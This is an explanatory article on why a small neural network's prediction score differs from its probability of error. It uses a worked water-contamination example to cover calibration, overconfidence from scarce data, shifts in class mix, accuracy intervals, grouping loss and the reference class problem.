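# Why a small neural network's prediction score is not its probability of error, and how to inspect borderline cases

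## What does a small neural network's score tell you, and how is it computed?

A neural network classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into classes. It passes measurements of a case through layers of simple arithmetic and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each class. The class with the highest number is the prediction. A small network learns from tens to thousands of cases and has only one or a few hidden layers. These are the layers of calculation between the measurements and the output.

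Software manuals call the output number a probability, a confidence score, or just a score. "Score" is the most neutral of these. "Confidence" then means the score of the predicted class.

Many people read a confidence of 0.88 as an 88% chance that the answer is right and a 12% chance that it is wrong. Vendors encourage this reading. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs*, the help pages for Amazon's image-recognition service, define a confidence score as a number that "indicates the probability that a given prediction is correct". IBM's *Confidence score*, a documentation page for object-detection software, describes a score of 0.75 as 75% confidence that the software has identified the object correctly. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reports that showing users such a number beside each prediction is common practice.

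Not everyone reads the number that way. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users about percentage confidence labels. Some took the percentage for the chance that the answer was correct. Others thought it meant the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source, and one assumed that a very confident system had already double-checked its work. Eight interviews about chatbots can't show how common each reading is among users of small classifiers, but they do show that people can interpret the same kind of label differently.

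### From two sensor readings to a score

In an invented example, a small network flags water samples as contaminated based on two inputs, the sensor readings x1 and x2. Both are standardised, so 0 is the average reading in the training data and 1 is one standard deviation above it. *Neural network models (supervised)*, part of the manual for the free Python library scikit-learn, recommends this kind of rescaling because such networks are sensitive to the scale of their inputs. New samples need the same rescaling as the training data.

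The building block of the network is the unit. As Jurafsky and Martin (2024) explain in *Speech and Language Processing*, a unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products along with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a non-linear function. The water network has two hidden units. Both use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

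h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)

The first hidden unit grows with the two readings taken together. The second stays at zero unless the second sensor reads higher than the first. An output unit then combines the two into a single number, the logit:

z = 2h1 − h2 − 1

A logit can take any value, positive or negative. To turn it into a score, the network applies the sigmoid, also called the logistic function:

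score = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

A logit of 0 gives a score of exactly 0.5, positive logits give higher scores, and negative logits give lower ones. In the last step, the network applies a threshold, flagging the sample as contaminated if the score is 0.5 or above and classing it as clean otherwise. The weights here are round numbers to keep the arithmetic short, but you can think of them as the result of training.

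Sample A, the first of three samples, has readings (1.0, 0.5). The first hidden unit computes 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.5. The second computes 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0. The logit is 2 × 1.5 − 0 − 1 = 2, and the score is 1 / (1 + exp(−2)) = 0.881.

Sample B has readings (0.4, 0.2), so h1 is 0.6 and h2 is again 0. The logit is 1.2 − 1 = 0.2, and the score is 0.550.

Sample C has readings (6, 4), far above anything in the training data on both sensors. Its h1 is 10, its h2 is 0, its logit is 19, and its score is less than a hundred-millionth below 1.

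| Sample | Readings (x1, x2) | h1 | h2 | Logit | Score | One minus confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.0, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| B | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.550 | 0.450 |
| C | (6, 4) | 10 | 0 | 19 | 0.999999994 | 0.000000006 |

The network flags all three as contaminated, so its confidence in each case equals the score. When the network classes a sample as clean, its confidence is one minus the score, so a score of 0.45 for "contaminated" is a confidence of 0.55 in "clean".

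When there are more than two classes, the network computes one logit per class and uses the softmax function instead of the sigmoid. Softmax raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, so the scores sum to 1. In a six-class example from Jurafsky and Martin, the two largest logits, 3.2 and 1.2, become scores of 0.74 and 0.10.

Both functions flatten out towards the ends, so large differences between logits can almost disappear in the scores. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a much larger network, which sorts pictures into 100 classes. The network classified one picture correctly with a confidence of 1.0 and another incorrectly with a confidence of 0.998. It ranked the second picture's true class only 27th. Although the two scores were nearly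 equal, a summary number computed from the logits was more than twice as high for the first picture (32.49) as for the second (14.08).

### Where the answer changes

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. Corso (2010), in *Bayesian Decision Theory*, describes it as the place where two classes tie. In the water network, they tie at a score of 0.5, or a logit of 0, so we can find the boundary by solving for the inputs that give a logit of 0.

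Where x1 exceeds x2, the second hidden unit outputs zero, so the logit is 2h1 − 1. This equals 0 when h1 is 0.5, so the boundary on this side is the line x1 + x2 = 0.5. Where x2 exceeds x1, the second unit outputs x2 − x1, and the logit becomes 2(x1 + x2) − (x2 − x1) − 1, or 3x1 + x2 − 1. The boundary there is the line 3x1 + x2 = 1. The two lines meet at (0.25, 0.25), where the boundary bends.

The hidden layer allows the boundary to bend. A single unit can only divide its inputs along one straight line. Jurafsky and Martin recount Minsky and Papert's 1969 proof that this rules out some very simple tasks, such as telling whether exactly one of two switches is on. The course notes *Neural Networks* explain that different ReLU units in a hidden layer are active in different regions of the input space. The boundary is then made of connected straight pieces. The water network can therefore treat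 the two sensors differently. Readings of (0.8, 0) give a logit of 0.6, so the network flags the sample as contaminated. Swapping the readings to (0, 0.8) gives a logit of −0.2, so the network classes the sample as clean.

In all three samples x1 is the larger reading, so the network calls the water clean unless the sum of the readings exceeds 0.5. The sum is 10 for C and 1.5 for A, but only 0.6 for B. If the first sensor had read 0.29 for B instead of 0.40, the network would have called the water clean.

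### Training, testing and accuracy

In practice, an engineer finds the weights by training the network on a training set, a collection of cases whose true class is already known, here perhaps from laboratory tests. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce a penalty called the cross-entropy loss. For a single case, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the score the network gives to the true class. If sample A were in the training set, its penalty would be 0.13 if it were really contaminated and 2.13 if it were clean. Different random starts can produce different weights and different accuracy, according to the scikit-learn documentation.

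A network usually does better on the cases it was trained on than on new ones. Engineers therefore keep some labelled cases out of training as a test set. Accuracy is the share of those test cases that the network classifies correctly, so 90 right answers out of 100 is an accuracy of 90%. Accuracy does not depend on how far each score is from the threshold. *Are Model Predictions Probabilities?*, an illustrated explainer from Google's PAIR research group, gives the example of a rain forecast in which scores of 0.6 and 0.9 count as the same prediction because both are above the threshold of 0.4. In the water example, a correct flag on B would add as much to the accuracy as a correct flag on C.

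A small neural network can give a high score after training on very little data. In a code example in scikit-learn's manual, the training set has only two cases, the point (0, 0) in one class and the point (1, 1) in the other. After training on these, a network with seven hidden units gives the new points (2, 2) and (1, 2) a score of 0.9998 each for the second class. The manual calls these scores "probability estimates", but a probability of 0.9998 would mean an error rate of about one in 5,000, which no method could establish from two cases. The example is only meant to show readers which commands to type, so it shouldn't be treated as a claim about accuracy.

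### The probability of error

The quantity that people hope to read off the score has an exact definition. Write X for the inputs of a case, x for their particular values, and Y for the true class. The probability of error of a case x is

P(Y differs from the predicted class, given X = x).

For sample A, this is the share of clean samples among all water samples, past and future, with readings of exactly (1.0, 0.5). It can be between 0 and 1 because two sensors do not capture everything about the water, so a clean sample and a contaminated one can produce the same readings.

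The textbook chapter *Bayesian decision theory* by Duda, Hart and Stork illustrates probability of error with fish on a conveyor belt. In its made-up figures, a fish that measures 14 on some scale is a sea bass with probability 0.92 and a salmon with probability 0.08, so calling it a sea bass has an 8% probability of error. The overall error rate is the average of these error probabilities across all measurements, weighted by how often each measurement occurs. One minus the accuracy on a test set is an estimate of that overall rate.

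The fish example is easy because the chapter assumes that all the relevant probabilities are known. For real water samples nobody knows them, and nobody can find them simply by counting because, as the chapter also points out, exactly the same measurement may never occur twice. One minus the confidence is therefore a tempting substitute for the probability of error, since it is always available, lies between 0 and 1, and is easy to compute.

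One minus the confidence depends on the network's weights, whereas the probability of error depends on the water and the sensors, and on the weights only through the class the network picks. Suppose an engineer doubles the weights and the bias of the output unit, so that the logit becomes 4h1 − 2h2 − 2. Every logit keeps its sign, so the boundary stays in place, every sample gets the same class as before, and the accuracy doesn't change. But A's logit is now 4 and its score is 0.982, so one minus the confidence has dropped from 11.9% to 1.8%. A's probability of error, which is the share of clean water among samples with its readings, has stayed the same.

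Calibration is a weaker property and easier to check. scikit-learn's *Probability calibration* gives the usual definition for two classes: of the cases that a well-calibrated classifier scores close to 0.8, about 80% belong to the class in question. This definition groups cases by their score, whereas the probability of error concerns cases with the same inputs. In the water network, the readings (1.0, 0.5), (1.5, 0) and (4.0, −2.5) all give a logit of 2 and a score of 0.881. Calibration at that score concerns all such samples pooled together, so the network could be calibrated there even if samples with one of these sets of readings were always contaminated and samples with another were often clean. In Google PAIR's extreme example, a forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain every day in a place where it rains on half the days. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated but provide no information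 specific to tomorrow.

The formula for the score doesn't make a network calibrated either. Tucker Kirven, in the blog post *Prediction Scores are not Probabilities*, blames softmax for much of the confusion, because people who search the web for how to get a probability out of a neural network are told to apply it. Softmax guarantees only that the scores are positive and sum to 1. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, make the same point about image-recognition networks, whose scores obey the basic rules of probability but aren't guaranteed to match how often things happen. Scores can also be too low. In Kirven's own test of a small two-layer network, answers with a score of about 0.80 were right every time.

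The word "score" is useful because it leaves open whether a classifier's output for a water sample matches how often such samples are contaminated, which is what someone testing the water needs to know. The post *model scores is a questionable concept* argues that the outputs are still probabilities, only bad ones, just as a biased sample is still a sample. This seems right as a point about language, and one can do probability arithmetic with the numbers, but it makes no difference to the person testing the water.

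For the three samples, the table gives one minus the confidence, and the probability of error is still unknown. We don't know whether the network is really wrong about 12% of the time on samples like A. B's score of 0.550 produces the same flag as a score of 0.881, so someone has to decide whether to accept the flag, ignore it or send the sample to a laboratory. C raises the question of why the network is most confident about a sample that resembles nothing in the training set. Taken at face value, its score puts the chance of a mistake at about one in 178 million.

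## When would the score equal the probability of being right?

It makes mathematical sense to call the score a probability, because the cross-entropy loss, which training reduces, is lowest on average when the score equals the true chance that a case belongs to the class. If a network reached that minimum for all possible inputs, one minus its confidence would be the probability of error. Small networks usually don't reach that minimum, because they have too few units or training cases, or because people use them in conditions that differ from the training data.

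### Why the loss favours the true probability

Take all water samples with the same readings x, and let p be the share of them that are contaminated. In symbols, p = P(Y = 1 given x), where Y = 1 means contaminated. The network gives all these samples the same score s. Each contaminated sample adds a penalty of −ln s and each clean one adds −ln(1 − s), so the average penalty is

L(s) = −p ln s − (1 − p) ln(1 − s).

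The slope of this function is

dL/ds = −p/s + (1 − p)/(1 − s) = (s − p) / (s(1 − s)).

The denominator is positive for every s between 0 and 1, so the slope is negative when s is below p and positive when s is above p. The minimum is therefore at s = p.

If 80% of the samples with certain readings are contaminated, the average penalty is 0.500 for a score of 0.8, 0.592 for a score of 0.6, and 0.929 for a score of 0.99. The score of 0.99 does worst because one sample in five is clean, and the penalty for each clean sample is 4.6.

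Squared error, an older alternative to cross-entropy, also has its minimum at s = p. Its average penalty is p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s², with slope 2(s − p). Statisticians call losses whose average is lowest at s = p "proper".

The classic statement of the result for neural networks is Richard and Lippmann's *Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a posteriori Probabilities* (1991), which gives short proofs for both losses and any number of classes. They wanted to correct a mistake that was almost the opposite of today's. At the time, many researchers treated the outputs as yes-or-no values and took anything far from 0 and 1 as a sign that the network needed more training. Richard and Lippmann pointed out that an output in the middle may be correct, because the classes may overlap there.

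Their proofs assume unlimited data and a network that can produce the right score everywhere. In practice, they wrote, the estimates are good only if the network is complex enough, there is enough training data, and the training cases reflect the real proportions of the classes and spread of cases within each class. Training also has to find good weights.

They checked this on simulated data with one input, where they knew the true probabilities. In their two-class problem, the true probability of the first class falls, rises and falls again as the input increases. A network with 24 hidden units, trained on 4,000 cases per class, followed this curve closely, especially where training cases were plentiful. The match got worse when they cut the data to 3,000 and then 1,000 cases per class, or the hidden layer to 12 and then 4 units. Good results also required careful tuning, since the estimates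 were fairly sensitive to the step size, which sets how far each training update moves the weights.

Even their smallest training set had 2,000 cases for a single input. Many small networks have more inputs and far fewer cases.

### Too few hidden units

The smallest possible network, logistic regression, has no hidden layer, only an output unit that turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a score. The logit of that score changes linearly with each input, so the score can't match the true probability everywhere if the logit of the true probability follows a curve.

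*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with one input, x. Half the cases belong to class 0, with x spread evenly between −3 and 1. The other half belong to class 1, with x spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of class 1 is therefore 0 when x is below −1, 0.5 when x is between −1 and 1, and 1 when x is above 1.

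Logistic regression can't produce these steps. Even with unlimited data and perfect training, its best fit is a logit of about 1.45x. The model is therefore overconfident at x = 0.9, where it gives a score of 0.79 but only half the cases belong to class 1, and underconfident at x = 1.1, where it gives 0.83 but all the cases belong to class 1.

A hidden layer with two ReLU units is enough to fix this example. The logit

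z = 50 max(0, x − 1) − 50 max(0, −x − 1)

is 0 throughout the middle region, which gives a score of 0.5, and it moves quickly towards certainty on either side. At x = 1.1 the score is already 0.993.

The number of units a network needs therefore depends on the shape of the true probability. Ito and Srinivasan, in *Bayesian decision theory on three layered neural networks*, show that a few hidden units can be enough when the logarithm of the ratio of the two class probabilities is a low-degree polynomial, as it is for most familiar distributions. For real data the engineer doesn't know the shape in advance, and adding units to be safe makes the next problem worse.

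### Too few training cases

The derivation above averages over all samples with the same readings, but a training set of a few hundred cases may contain only one such sample. If that sample is contaminated, its penalty is −ln s, which keeps falling as s approaches 1, and the training set has no uncontaminated sample with the same readings to keep the score at 0.8.

*Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) describes the same problem as one of counting. If S out of N samples with certain readings are contaminated, the estimate of the probability of contamination that best fits the data is S/N. If there is only one sample and it is contaminated, that estimate is 1. Assuming beforehand that all values of the probability are equally likely gives (S + 1)/(N + 2) instead, which is 2/3 for the same sample. The second estimate leans towards 0.5 when data are scarce, so it isn't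 strictly calibrated then, but it is less prone to confident mistakes.

A network can't set the score of each training case separately, because all the scores depend on the same weights. It gets closer as the number of weights grows relative to the number of cases. A network with 10 inputs and 20 hidden units has 241 weights and biases, which is more than the number of cases in many small training sets.

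The size of the effect can be calculated for logistic regression. Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, simulated 4,000 cases with 800 measurements each. The data followed a logistic regression, so the model was correctly specified, but the fitted weights were still centred on about 1.5 times their true values. A case with a true logit of 2, or a probability of 0.88, would typically get a logit of about 3 and a score of 0.95. With ten cases per measurement instead of five, the factor was still 1.17. Both ratios satisfy common rules of thumb for how much data is enough.

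The weights come out too large because training fits chance patterns in the training cases as well as the real pattern. This makes the classes look further apart in the training set than they are among new cases, and the weights are fitted to that larger separation.

In the extreme case, some set of weights separates the training classes perfectly. Doubling those weights always lowers the loss, so there is no best fit, and the scores keep moving towards 0 and 1 as training continues. Sur and Candès report that when the measurements carry no information about the class, perfect separation is the normal outcome in large data sets once the number of measurements per case exceeds half the number of cases. When the measurements are informative, fewer are needed. The two-case example in scikit-learn's manual, with scores of 0.9998, is also perfectly separable.

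In *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) proved that correctly specified logistic regression without regularisation is overconfident at every score above 0.5. The gap between the score and the observed frequency is roughly proportional to d/n, where d is the number of measurements per case and n is the number of cases. The proof applies in the limit where d and n both grow large while n stays well above d. In simulations with 100 measurements per case and between 400 and 10,000 cases, the results closely matched the theory.

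They also trained a logistic regression model on 25,000 real photographs in five classes. The model was overconfident with the true labels, and also with artificial labels drawn from a fitted logistic model, which were certain to follow the form that logistic regression assumes.

The theorem doesn't show what happens with only a handful of inputs. Bai and colleagues note that when the number of measurements is fixed and the number of cases grows, classical theory gives an error that is about equally likely to go in either direction. For a logistic regression on two water sensors, chance variation in the sample could therefore matter more than any systematic overconfidence. The results also cover only models without a hidden layer. They make overconfidence likely in a small network with many weights and few cases, but they don't show how large it would be.

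### Regularisation and early stopping

Engineers have two common ways to stop weights from growing too large. Regularisation adds a penalty for large weights to the loss. Early stopping ends training before the weights have fully adapted to the training set, usually when the loss on a separate validation set stops falling. Bai and colleagues expect regularisation to reduce overconfidence in their setting, as long as it shrinks the weights without spoiling their direction too much. Regularising too strongly or stopping too early can leave the network underconfident.

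Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, give an exact condition for a simple case. The two classes are equally common, and the inputs in each follow a bell curve of the same shape. The logits of a model without a hidden layer then also follow two bell curves, one per class. Let r be the standard deviation of the logits within a class, and let a be the distance between the two class averages, measured in those standard deviations. Berta and colleagues call r the confidence level and a the expertise level. If the bell curves lie symmetrically around 0, the true log-odds of a case with a given logit are

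(a / r) × logit.

The model is calibrated when r equals a. Rescaling the weights changes r but leaves a alone, and with it the accuracy. With a = 1.6, the model is right 79% of the time at any r, but the meaning of a score of 0.881 changes a lot:

| Standard deviation of the logits (r) | Accuracy | Share correct among answers given at 0.881 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 79% | 96% | Underconfident |
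| 1.6 | 79% | 88% | Calibrated |
| 2.0 | 79% | 83% | Overconfident |
| 3.0 | 79% | 74% | Overconfident |

Ordinary training does not force r to equal a. Berta and colleagues split the loss on new cases into calibration error, which relabelling the scores could remove, and refinement error, which would remain and measures how poorly the scores separate the classes. They found that the two errors reach their minimums at different moments in training, and proved that for logistic regression they do so at different strengths of regularisation. An engineer who picks the moment with the lowest validation loss therefore gets a compromise that minimises neither calibration error nor refinement error.

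They recommend choosing the point in training with the lowest refinement error, then rescaling the logits. They tested this on 196 tabular data sets with models that included a simple multilayer network. It helped on most of the 65 data sets with at least 10,000 cases. Results were noisier on smaller data sets, so the advantage for a network trained on a few hundred cases is uncertain.

### When minimising the loss is enough

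A network can be calibrated without matching the true probability for every set of inputs, like the forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every day. Calibration requires that no rule for replacing each score with another, based on the score alone, could lower the average loss on new cases.

Suppose only 70% of the samples scored 0.881 are contaminated. Replacing 0.881 with 0.70 for all of them lowers their average penalty from 0.727 to 0.611. If no such replacement helps at any score, every score must already match the observed frequency of contamination. Błasiok and colleagues prove that the converse is also true, and that both results hold approximately. For squared error, if no gradual relabelling of the scores can lower the loss by more than 0.01, the calibration error is at most 0.1 on a measure that is zero only for perfect calibration.

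This may explain why some deep networks are well calibrated without any correction. A few extra layers can carry out a relabelling, so if one would help, thorough training has probably found it already. Błasiok and colleagues present this as a plausible intuition and haven't proved it for real training procedures. Logistic regression has no extra layers to do this. A network with one small hidden layer can adjust its logits somewhat, but it may need all its units to draw the decision boundary.

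The condition also applies to the loss on new cases, but training lowers the loss on the training set. The two losses are almost the same when the data set is massive. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that an earlier generation of image classifiers was poorly calibrated because engineers trained them to fit small data sets exactly. A small network trained on few cases could be poorly calibrated for the same reason.

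*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a stronger guarantee for large networks. It proves that minimising squared error produces calibration both overall and within every sizeable group of cases that a network of k units could pick out, for all but at most (k + 2)/α network sizes. Here, √α is the largest acceptable error.

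The proof uses the fact that the lowest achievable loss lies between 0 and 1 and never rises as the network grows. Adding k + 2 units can therefore lower it by a large amount at only a limited number of sizes. At all other sizes, a badly calibrated network can't have the lowest achievable loss, because correcting it would lower the loss by more than adding k + 2 units could.

With k = 10 and an accepted error of 0.1, α is 0.01 and the theorem allows up to 1,200 exceptional sizes. Every size below 1,200 units could therefore be an exception, including the 20 hidden units of the network an engineer has built. A few extra units are also most likely to bring a large improvement when the network is small. The theorem further assumes unlimited data and nearly perfect training, which Błasiok and colleagues call highly unrealistic.

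### A different mix of cases

Even if a network's scores are accurate for one mix of cases, they can be wrong for another. Suppose the engineer trained the water network on equal numbers of contaminated and clean samples, and sample A's score of 0.881 was exactly right for that mix. A water company then uses the network in a region where only 5% of samples are contaminated.

The odds of contamination are the probability divided by one minus the probability. For A in the training mix, they are 0.881/0.119, or 7.4. By Bayes' rule, these odds are the product of two numbers. One is how much more common A's readings are among contaminated samples than among clean ones, and the other is the ratio of contaminated to clean samples overall. The second number was 1 in training, so the readings alone account for the 7.4. In the new region the ratio is 0.05/0.95, or 0.0526. The odds become

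7.4 × 0.0526 = 0.389,

and the probability of contamination is 0.389/1.389, or 0.28.

If the company keeps the original network and threshold, it will still flag samples like A, and those flags will be wrong 72% of the time rather than the apparent 12%.

The correction needs no retraining. Richard and Lippmann describe it as dividing each class's score by that class's share of the training data and multiplying by its share in actual use. The results then need rescaling to sum to 1. The shares in actual use can come from records that list only the classes, such as health statistics on how common a disease is.

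In the water network, this means subtracting 2.94 from every logit. Sample B's score drops from 0.550 to 0.06, while sample C's, with its logit of 19, stays above 0.999999. The network now flags only samples that originally scored above 0.95, so it classifies sample A as clean with a confidence of 0.72.

The correction works only if the original scores were right for the training mix, and if contaminated and clean samples each look the same in the new region as they did in training. A new pollutant or an ageing sensor would break the second assumption. It would also fail if the engineer had deliberately trained the network on more of the cases it often confuses, a practice that Richard and Lippmann warn can spoil the probability estimates.

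Franck and colleagues give similar examples from other fields, such as a factory that changes its supplier of materials, or a hospital where treatments and patients change over the years. They use a more general formula for correcting a score s:

corrected score = δs^γ / (δs^γ + (1 − s)^γ).

δ multiplies the odds, and γ scales the logits. The change of mix in the water example has δ = 0.0526 and γ = 1. γ should be below 1 if the weights are too large and above 1 if they are too small. Knowing how common contamination is in the region is enough to set δ for a change of mix, but finding the right γ requires samples with both a score and a laboratory result.

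## What does a reported accuracy say about one case?

Accuracy is an average over all the test cases, so it can be high even if the network does little better than a coin toss on some of them. Suppose the engineer tests the water network on 200 new samples with laboratory results, and the network gets 184 right. Its accuracy is 92%, and people who hear that figure may assume every answer has an 8% chance of being wrong.

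Splitting these invented results by score gives a different picture:

| Score for "contaminated" | Samples | Errors | Error rate | Errors implied by the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 to 0.65 | 20 | 9 | 45% | 7 to 10 |
| Below 0.35 or above 0.65 | 180 | 7 | 3.9% | about 1.8 |
| All | 200 | 16 | 8% | about 9 to 12 |

The middle band holds a tenth of the samples and more than half of the errors. Sample B scored 0.550, which puts it in this band, so 8% is much too low an estimate of its chance of error.

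The last column adds up one minus the confidence over the samples in each row, which gives the number of errors the scores imply. In the middle band, this is roughly the number of errors that occurred. On the other 180 samples, the network made 7 errors, an accuracy of about 96%, but its mean confidence of 0.99 implies only about 1.8. If the scores were right, seven or more errors would occur in only about one test in 400.

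Sample A, with a confidence of 0.881, is in the larger group but isn't typical of it. The values of one minus the confidence add up to 1.8 over the 180 samples. A contributes 0.119 to that total, so at most 15 samples can have a confidence as low as A's. The 3.9% therefore comes mostly from samples with higher scores. The test set may contain nothing like sample C.

Accuracy can also be high when a program gets every case in one class wrong. In the region where only 5% of samples are contaminated, a program that called every sample clean would be 95% accurate and miss every contaminated sample.

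### How precise are these figures?

Another 200 samples would give somewhat different numbers. The Wilson interval is a standard way to show how different they might be. For an observed share f among n cases, its ends are

(f + z²/2n ± z √(f(1 − f)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval, which should contain the true share in about 95% of repeated tests.

The interval runs from 87% to 95% for the accuracy, from 26% to 66% for the error rate in the middle band, and from 1.9% to 7.8% for the error rate on the other samples. The engineer can be fairly sure that the middle band has a higher error rate, but the rate for samples like B could be one in four or one in two. If it were 66%, the opposite answer would be right more often than the network's. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many cases, so the engineer would have to test 800 samples to get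 80 in the middle band.

These intervals account only for chance in drawing the test samples. Several common mistakes make a network look better than it is, and a larger n does not correct them.

Tuning on the test set inflates the reported accuracy. Suppose the engineer trains 20 networks from different random starts, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and reports the one that does best on the 200 test samples. If the networks made their errors independently, the best score would average about 94%. Networks trained on the same data tend to fail on the same samples, so the gain would be smaller, but the chosen network's accuracy on new samples would still be about 90%. Using test accuracy to choose the threshold or decide when to stop training also inflates the result. Making these choices on a separate validation set avoids the problem.

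Near-duplicates are harder to notice. If the field team filled two bottles at every site and the engineer divided the bottles at random between training and testing, many test bottles would have a twin from the same site in the training set. If 80 of the 200 test bottles do, and the network gets all 80 right, its accuracy on the other 120 is only 87%. Assigning whole sites to either training or testing prevents this. Twins within the test set also make the Wilson interval too narrow, because 200 bottles from 100 sites carry less information than 200 bottles from 200 sites.

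The test samples may be easier than those the network is later used on. If the engineer had left out the 20 samples in the middle band because they looked ambiguous, the accuracy would have been 96%. If 30% of samples in a new region fell in that band, and the error rate in each row stayed the same, the accuracy there would be 84%.

### Calibrated, but wrong for every case

More test samples would narrow the intervals, but the intervals would still describe groups of samples. Even a perfectly calibrated score can be the wrong probability for every case that gets it. Suppose a network gives a confidence of 0.8 to two equally large groups of cases. Each answer has a 95% chance of being right in the first group and a 65% chance in the second. The average is 80%, so the network is calibrated at this score. But the probability of error is 5% for each case in the first group and 35% for each case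 in the second, not the 20% that the score implies.

The grouping loss measures this spread. For squared error, the grouping loss at a score s is the variance of the true probabilities among all cases with that score:

GL(s) = Var[P(the answer is right, given X), given score = s].

In the example, both groups are 0.15 away from their average, so the grouping loss is 0.15², or 0.0225. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, use a known result that splits a classifier's average loss into three parts:

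average loss = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss.

The irreducible loss comes from real unpredictability, which would remain even if the network knew every true probability. If the network in the example gave both groups a confidence of 0.9 instead of 0.8, its average squared error would be

0.17 = 0.01 + 0.0225 + 0.1375.

Recalibration, which adjusts scores to match observed frequencies, would change the 0.9 to 0.8 and remove the 0.01. The 0.0225 would stay, because recalibration gives all cases with the same score the same new score.

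The water network could have this problem, since it gives the same score to readings as different as (1.0, 0.5) and (4.0, −2.5). Perez-Lebel and colleagues construct examples in which the true probability varies in a direction that doesn't change the network's weighted sum. The classifier is calibrated and has the best possible accuracy, yet almost all its scores differ from the true probabilities.

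Computing a real network's grouping loss requires the true probabilities, which are unknown, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound. They collect test cases with similar scores, use half of them to find regions where the network does better or worse, and measure the accuracy in each region on the other half. If accuracy differs between regions by more than chance and the small differences in score can explain, there is grouping loss. The method misses differences within a region, so a low estimate doesn't prove that the loss is small.

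On ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of familiar objects, most of the large pretrained image classifiers tested had substantial grouping loss. These classifiers are very different from a network with two hidden units. One of them, ConvNeXt Tiny, had an estimated grouping loss of 0.036, which means that true probabilities typically lie about 0.19 away from the average for their score. Recalibration reduced its calibration loss from 0.017 to almost zero, but its estimated grouping loss was then 0.039.

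On ordinary photographs like those in the training data, the estimated grouping loss was 0.003 or less. A language model showed the same pattern, with estimates of zero for topics it had seen in training and 0.015 for new ones. Grouping loss therefore seems to be mainly a problem when cases differ from the training data, at least for networks this large. A network with only a few hidden units discards more of the information in its inputs, so it could have more grouping loss on familiar cases too. These experiments don't test that. The method needs a lot of data. Perez-Lebel and colleagues suggest about 15 score bands and a dozen cases per region. With 200 test samples, each band would have only about 13 cases, enough for one region.

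Whether grouping loss changes any decisions depends on how close the score is to the threshold. In the example with a confidence of 0.8, the predicted class is the better guess for both groups. Suppose B's score of 0.55 also covers two equal groups, one contaminated 70% of the time and the other 40%. The spread is the same as before, but the network flags both groups, and its flags are wrong 60% of the time in the second. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) proves the general result that a given amount of grouping loss harms decisions most when the calibrated score is at the decision threshold.

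They also tested six pretrained language models on 14 hate-speech data sets. Elaborate recalibration methods brought no more benefit than a simple one. Methods that also used the input, such as retraining the last layer, improved decisions further. The estimated harm from grouping loss explained about half of the variation in that extra benefit, while the usual calibration measures explained a tenth or less. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) describes another way to estimate grouping loss, which uses a more powerful reference model's predictions in place of the true probabilities. The estimate is only as good as the reference model, and one trained on a few hundred cases would have the same problems as the original network.

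### Which cases are "like this one"?

Grouping loss is a modern form of the reference class problem. To estimate the chance that an answer is wrong, you have to count errors among similar cases, and there are many ways to decide which cases are similar. Sample B belongs to the full test set, where the error rate is 8%, and to the middle band, where it is 45%. The rate might be different again among samples from the same river, or samples taken after heavy rain.

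Using everything known about a case doesn't work either, because it leaves too few matching cases to estimate a probability, as Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein explain in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022). Some details have to be left out, and the answer depends on which ones. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (2010) describes how valid medical methods that use different risk factors can give the same patient very different risks.

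The reference class for calibration is all cases with the same score, as *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (2024) explains. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, shows how little this can tell us about an individual. In Hu's invented example, Emily is white, female and 20 years old, and has a risk score of 8, which is supposed to mean 80%. The scores are calibrated within each race and each age group, but not within each sex.

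| People with a score of 8 | Share with the outcome |
|---|---|
| White | 80% |
| Aged 20 | 80% |
| Female | 67.5% |
| White, female and aged 20 | 70% |

Emily belongs to all four groups. Hu points out that requiring calibration in every possible group would not solve the problem, because only a perfect predictor could achieve it. For any other predictor, one can define a group of exactly the cases it gets wrong. In the water test, that group has 16 samples and an accuracy of zero.

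Defining the probability of error over the group of samples with exactly the same readings avoids the problem. This gives the probability a definite meaning, but the group still depends on the choice of sensors. Adding a third sensor would split the group and change the probability.

Roth and colleagues accept that individual probabilities are unknowable, but show that people who share the same data needn't keep disagreeing about them. If two models give substantially different probabilities for many cases, their average predictions also differ on some large group of cases. Counting outcomes in that group proves at least one model wrong, and correcting that model makes it more accurate. After a limited number of rounds, the two models agree on almost all cases, and experts can look at the few that remain. Agreement doesn't guarantee that the models are right, though. The method also needs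 enough data to measure the outcome in each disputed group, and 20 samples, as in the middle band, can settle very little.

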